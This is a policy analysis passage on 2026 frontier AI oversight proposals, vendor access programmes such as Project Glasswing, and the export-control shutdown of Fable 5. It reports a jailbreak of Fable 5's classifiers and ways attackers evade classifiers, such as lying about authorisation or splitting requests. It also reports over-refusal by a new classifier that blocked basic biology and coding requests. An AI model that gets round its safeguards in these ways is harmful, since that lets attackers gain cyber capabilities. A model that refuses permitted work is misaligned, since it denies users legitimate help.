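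Sexton also worries that assessors paid by the laboratories could approve models without real scrutiny. To discourage this, the bill takes away an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives IVOs a good reason to record their doubts, but it may also lead them to protect themselves by recommending far more precautions than they think necessary.

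Few organisations could do the job at present. Khan questions whether a private profession is needed, since the United States has only about five frontier laboratories. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to carry out themselves. With so few companies, government staff could do the work sooner, would not depend on fees from the laboratories, and could use classified information more easily. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first available one getting its licence. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, no developer would have to hire one until at least 18 months after the bill became law.

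### Testing without a veto

OpenAI published its paper on June 2, the day Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. The company proposed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to let CAISI evaluate those models before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and computing power. CAISI would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to launch. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

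The law would also set CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wanted several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts the value of not putting a government censor between a company and its customers.

A developer might well hesitate to override a published warning, because its customers, its insurers and the lawyers of anyone the model later harmed would read it. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would matter to any company hoping to sell to the government.

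Khan thinks these pressures are adequate for most risks but not for the worst ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse, because the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or give it a limited extension when it ran late, so that developers did not get permission by default because the agency was overworked.

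OpenAI's plan would formally give the government less control over a release than it had in practice that month. White House officials asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 without any legal power to require it, and OpenAI agreed. Under the plan, OpenAI could have waited for CAISI's report, published it and launched on the day it had chosen, though officials could still have made an informal request.

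### Clearance, and Anthropic's menu of powers

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three.

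Developers would publish a system card with each major release and a report on their overall level of risk every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic foresees that companies might look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

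On the power to block a model, Anthropic offers lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, an agency could act in any of these cases:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

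The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could limit these powers, for example by requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy or by barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Under that last limit, government testers who found a serious danger could not act on it unless the developer or its evaluator had found it too. The limit would have prevented an action like June's against Fable 5, which is presumably part of its appeal to Anthropic, but it would also waste what government testers know from classified sources.

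Anthropic's framework is also less like aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests. A new aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, whereas a developer under this framework could release a model first, and the agency would look for violations afterward. Anthropic says lawmakers could even start with a lighter system and strengthen it later.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). In June, Anthropic had written of "significant" risk. A model that would help a competent amateur make a pathogen over the next two years poses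 a significant risk, but a government lawyer might struggle to convince a judge that the risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The two December proposals come closer to the FAA. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models became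 more capable, and could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

### Rules in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

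The provider does this testing itself and needs no permission to launch, so the European duties belong mostly under disclosure. However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. This gives Europe a way to stop a dangerous model, but normally after people have started using it.

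China requires clearance for AI services offered to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which seven agencies issued in 2023, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including any popular chatbot. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities, who in practice expect both before launch.

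The Chinese assessment mainly covers what a chatbot says. Providers have to uphold "core socialist values" and test for risks including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The measures exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without this assessment. China's experience suggests that companies can keep releasing models when they need official clearance, but it gives little indication of how long a serious test for hacking or weapons capabilities would take.

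### Delay, outdated standards and the race with China

AI laboratories release new models every few months, and Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to make a decision. Sexton cites, for example, a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A slow review of AI models would also delay tools that hospitals or software companies could use to defend themselves.

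Supporters of review mostly respond by proposing time limits. The White House cut the government's access period from 90 days in earlier drafts of its June order to 30 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Sexton would make every decision to block a model temporary and give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so that they would lose little by waiting. GPT-5.6's limited preview was short, but CAISI was dealing with only one urgent model then and had OpenAI's experts available. Under a mandatory system, CAISI might have to examine several models at once, along with every major update. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Khan expects a shortage of staff more than of computers, because anyone qualified for the work could earn more at an AI laboratory.

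Another objection is that a law written in 2026 would soon require the wrong tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the IVOs choose their methods, and any IVO whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. The Under Secretary would also review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but could raise, not lower, the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Anthropic raises the same possibility and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

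Flexible standards risk giving companies influence over their own review, because an agency that can easily rewrite its tests will depend on advice from the people who understand the models best, most of whom work for those companies. Khan would let the laboratories contribute but keep the final wording with the agency, and would have it publish its methods and consult the public before changing a binding rule. These steps take time, so lawmakers cannot fully answer the objection about outdated standards without strengthening the one about delay.

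Opponents also fear that American companies would wait for permission while Chinese ones moved ahead. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, seems to share this concern. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting regulation that keeps pace "without undermining American innovation". The bill would apply to any company operating in American commerce that had trained a large enough model, so a Chinese developer with American customers would have the same duties, at least on paper.

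A delay before public release also reduces a laboratory's sales more than it slows its research, because its scientists can keep using the new model to build the next one while the government tests it. The objection is therefore weak against a review that covers only public launches. It is stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which would also apply to internal use and the pace of research. But a model could escape its developer's control during internal use or research, before any customer had seen it, so exempting those stages to protect America's lead would lose much of the safety benefit.

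### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December, and the House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The Senate seemed close to a bill of its own that month. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce one within a week. They were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the Commerce Secretary ask for proof, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill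 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but that Trump saw no role for Congress.

On September 16, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other groups joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) in writing to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. By September 29 the Senate's AI safety talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

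The three proposals that followed in December were stronger, but only the SAFE AI Act had backers from both parties. Democratic representative Lori Trahan introduced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had led the July version with her and was still in talks about the new one. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Khan had warned that this could leave a gap of several years between the end of the state laws and the start of a working federal system. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

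The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, which Democrats will control. Trump could still veto the bills. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it early in 2027, government evaluators would probably not start work inside the laboratories until the second half of 2028.

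## Vendors that choose who may use a model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose who may use it without waiting for a law. Every request comes from an account, and the company decides which model and filters each account gets. In a staged release, it admits a small group first, watches how they use the model, and later admits more people or removes some filters.

### Why defenders would get it first

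A model that finds security flaws helps both software maintainers and attackers. If everyone gets it on the same day, maintainers have to find and patch every flaw and persuade users to install the patches, while an attacker needs only one flaw that remains unpatched. But maintainers can't use the model to prepare for the next company's release if the vendor withholds it from everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic wanted maintainers to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

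The software developer Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day Anthropic announced the restriction. But the plan works only if defenders fix the flaws they find, and if the people Anthropic admits are neither attackers nor careless with their accounts.

### Project Glasswing

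Anthropic chose its first partners mostly because their software is widely used. Besides Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, they included Google, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Partners were to use Mythos Preview for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered them and the other participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

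On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Many others wanted to join. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

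Mythos Preview found flaws that older methods had missed for years. One was in a 16-year-old line of code in FFmpeg, a program that many other products use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, so that an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

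By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but its figure is unusually good evidence for Glasswing because it counts vulnerabilities that were fixed.

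### How many flaws have maintainers repaired?

Outsiders can follow repairs only in the open-source software that Anthropic itself scans. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded the early counts in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has updated them since.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
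| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Most of the possible flaws remain unchecked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and judged 94% to be real, but that 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no need to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

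VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is more persuasive about the burden on maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's new scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

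VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and therefore doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. But attackers would also have used few of them if defenders had fixed them first, so the low number doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were.

Flaws are now easier to find than to fix. In May, serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can patch faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker, publicly available model. Control over the code seems to have affected the speed of repair more than access to the best model did.

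A patch also protects only the people who install it. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Once attackers have a similar model, they could use any published patch to work out how to attack users who are slow to update.

These open-source figures test selective access only indirectly, since Anthropic could have done the scanning without giving any partner the model. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than three times the dashboard's count of possible flaws, so most were presumably in partners' own products, where companies can fix flaws without telling anyone. Anthropic has more of this evidence than its critics do, yet Anthropic (2026) conceded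 in October that the project had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It began offering open-source projects free scans and sending engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had already announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, with patching among the priorities.

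### One model sold as two products

Under Glasswing, Anthropic kept an entire model from the public. In June, it applied the restriction through filters instead, releasing Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners.

Fable 5 works with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests by looking for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. A customer could therefore buy nearly all of the model's general ability for less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

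On June 2, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it judged its own filters "robust enough". Testers had found no universal jailbreak by then, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it could detect it before anyone used it on a large scale.

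The pairing lets far more people benefit from a model, but anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use the capabilities Anthropic reserves for its partners. With Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get an account.

The filters also affect people doing unrelated work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark. The two models have identical weights, but the cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The blogger also noted that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. This is less alarming than a break of Fable itself because the fallback model is less capable.

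Anthropic kept the pairing when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cyber programme's rules also let individuals on an ordinary paid plan apply for its lowest tier, although *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as limited to authorised organisations. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview.

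### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI made a similar arrangement. It already had a Trusted Access for Cyber programme when it restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter. OpenAI then gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reconstruct attacks. Only vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners got unrestricted access.

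OpenAI offered specialists a less restricted version of a model, whereas Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from everyone except specialists. By June, both companies offered a filtered product to the public and a less restricted one to people they had vetted. Google limits its Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners, which seems to give independent researchers less access.

### What the controls can enforce

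In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules, which now cover Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
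| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic decides most access applications itself, but it reviews those for Specialized Access with the US government. The government had already sought a say in choosing OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6.

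Applicants must first prove their identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence of security work, such as professional certificates or public credit for finding a flaw. Accounts that fail identity checks or connect from unsupported places risk a ban, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. These checks keep out casual impostors and give the company a name to pursue if something goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence of intentions, since a hostile government could set up a genuine company with qualified staff, and an honest employee could turn dishonest after approval.

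A thief who takes over an approved account avoids the identity check. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor login and makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier will need a login method that resists phishing. None of this would stop an intruder who controlled an approved user's computer while that person was logged in. The higher tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices, but applicants themselves attest to these measures.

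The tiers and classifiers limit what an approved user can do. A Defense Access user who asks for help with an attack should be blocked, and every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and physical damage. A classifier can recognise an exploit more easily than it can tell whether the target's owner agreed to the test. An attacker can lie about permission or split a job into requests that each look harmless. Stricter classifiers would catch more of these requests but would also block more requests from defenders.

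Stored records help vendors detect attacks that no single request reveals. Since June, Anthropic's policy has been to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across many requests. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts is harder to spot, and a quick attack may be over before anyone reads the records. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme internally without retention. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, only exempt organisations can use the programme for now, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires.

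Contract terms restrict resale. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells. Its staff can use the model for a customer, but the customer must never prompt it or see its raw output. Honest firms will probably follow this rule, but a dishonest one could pass a stranger's requests through its own account, where they might look like its ordinary work. The caps of 75 and 25 users make this harder on a large scale, though many people can send requests through one login.

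Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. A ban requires no court case or new law, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written.

### A gatekeeper that profits from the gate

Selective access helps prevent misuse, but it also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they decide which defenders get the best tools and earn money from those tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, which gave them an advantage over competitors that had to wait. Anthropic's current rules create a more direct conflict of interest, because security companies need its permission to build products on the less restricted models while Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security.

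The speed of the general release made some observers more suspicious. Tech Brew noted that Anthropic had spent two months calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and then bet that a version with guardrails could make it a lot of money. VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was largely marketing.

Outside tests are evidence against the theory that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview as marketing. UK AISI reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, although the publicity may have offset some of the lost revenue.

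The main defence of the arrangement is that nobody else could have acted as quickly. In April, no federal agency had a procedure for deciding who should get such a model, and officials did not finish their voluntary framework until August. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on April 7. They would have lost most of that time if they had waited for an independent body to decide who got access.

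The need for speed is a stronger reason for Anthropic to decide who gets access in an emergency than for it to do so permanently. In April, the company suggested that an independent body drawn from government and industry might be the ideal home for such projects "in the medium term". By December, it was still writing the rules and deciding most applications. Its programme page listed no appeal for rejected applicants, who could only reapply after seven days.

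## Export controls on models and on access to them

The government can override a vendor's choice of users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to override Anthropic's decisions, made three days earlier, to sell Fable 5 to the public and to give Mythos 5 to selected partners. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Congress passed the current law, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

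### The case for export controls

That month, export controls were one of the few ways officials could stop a model they thought was dangerous. The executive order on testing disclaimed any licensing power, nobody had yet introduced the FRONTIER Act, and a company could refuse a request. Export controls were already law, and the department could apply them to one company by letter, without first writing a rule, and enforce the letter with criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

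Export controls are also suited to part of the danger. They have long covered dual-use technology, meaning civilian technology with military uses, and a model that writes working cyberattacks is a plausible example. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticizes the letter's legal reasoning but accepts that public facts supported the fear that foreign military intelligence services would get these capabilities.

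*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives an export lawyer's argument that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the transfer and settle the technical merits later. A mistaken suspension is also easier to reverse than a mistaken transfer, since a company can switch a model back on, but nobody can take an exploit back from an intelligence service that has copied it. This is a good argument for a short suspension on thin evidence but a poor one for a long suspension, so it depends on someone settling the merits quickly.

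### Licences, is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Many of these items need no licence for most destinations. BIS lists sensitive items and the countries to which exporting them requires a licence, and it has separate rules for items that might reach particular users, such as a foreign military intelligence agency.

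BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter telling it that it now needs a licence for specified items or recipients. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with public rules.

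US regulations can treat sharing technology within the country as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, this counts as a "deemed export" to India. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

Before June 2026, the government's export controls on AI mainly restricted chips. The Biden administration tried to control models directly with its AI Diffusion Rule, announced a week before it left office in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Another law firm, King & Spalding, noted that the rule excluded open-weight models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would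 not enforce the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

The administration's own letter to Anthropic 13 months later went further in one respect than the Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled copies of a model's weights. The letter covered foreigners who only typed questions into a model on Anthropic's servers.

### How both models went offline

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

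Accounts of June 12 come mostly from unnamed people on each side. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official recalls spending hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

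Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy obtained by Bloomberg, whose report News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and mentioned the penalties, but did not say why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered Canadian customers as well as Chinese ones, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

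The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka found it ironic that Anthropic, in keeping with its emphasis on privacy, had not collected nationality data and so could not cut off fewer users.

But such data would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the controls could apply when a coding tool or sales platform passes on a foreign employee's request. Anthropic would then have needed to know the nationality of people who had never opened an account with it.

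A rule based on nationality is also poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the method that alarmed officials. The shutdown blocked the method for everyone only because the company had no narrower way to comply.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes mainly from what officials and advisers said afterwards. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and had acted "reluctantly" after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP reported that a senior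 White House official had told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

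Many security specialists agreed. More than 80 executives signed an open letter disputing that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage and pointing out that AI had been writing working exploits since the previous year. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen Amazon's research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward attack. Anthropic had engaged an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, to review the research, and a source cited in Fortune (2026) suggested that this choice inflamed tensions with the White House.

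Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But the administration offered no public evidence against the results, so Anthropic has the better argument about what this bypass revealed. Officials had a stronger point about uncertainty, because the safeguards had failed within days of launch and nobody could establish in one afternoon whether a similar prompt would get more out of the model.

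Officials may also have been acting on a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a group in China had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public and which Amazon's method did not concern. But officials may have named both products simply because they share a model. Semafor could not establish who had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune (2026). Some observers suspected retaliation for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

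### The return of Mythos 5, then Fable 5

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the department lifted the controls in two steps.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | On sale to the public | Open to selected partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 to 30 | Off for everyone | Exempt for approved US organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
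| From July 1 | On sale worldwide | Free of export controls, but Anthropic still coordinates wider access with the government |

Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, exempted the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

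The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who uses it, because officials could check a hundred organisations but not the general public. However, it also gave the department Anthropic's former role of choosing who could use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter that Reuters saw. The letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

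Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with company engineers available during testing. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and help in writing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

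Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for the shutdown looks weaker. Sacks could reply that the company had fixed a problem that Amodei had reportedly declined to fix. But the fix took about two weeks, and Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

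The repair inconvenienced ordinary users, because the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that days after Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their programming work.

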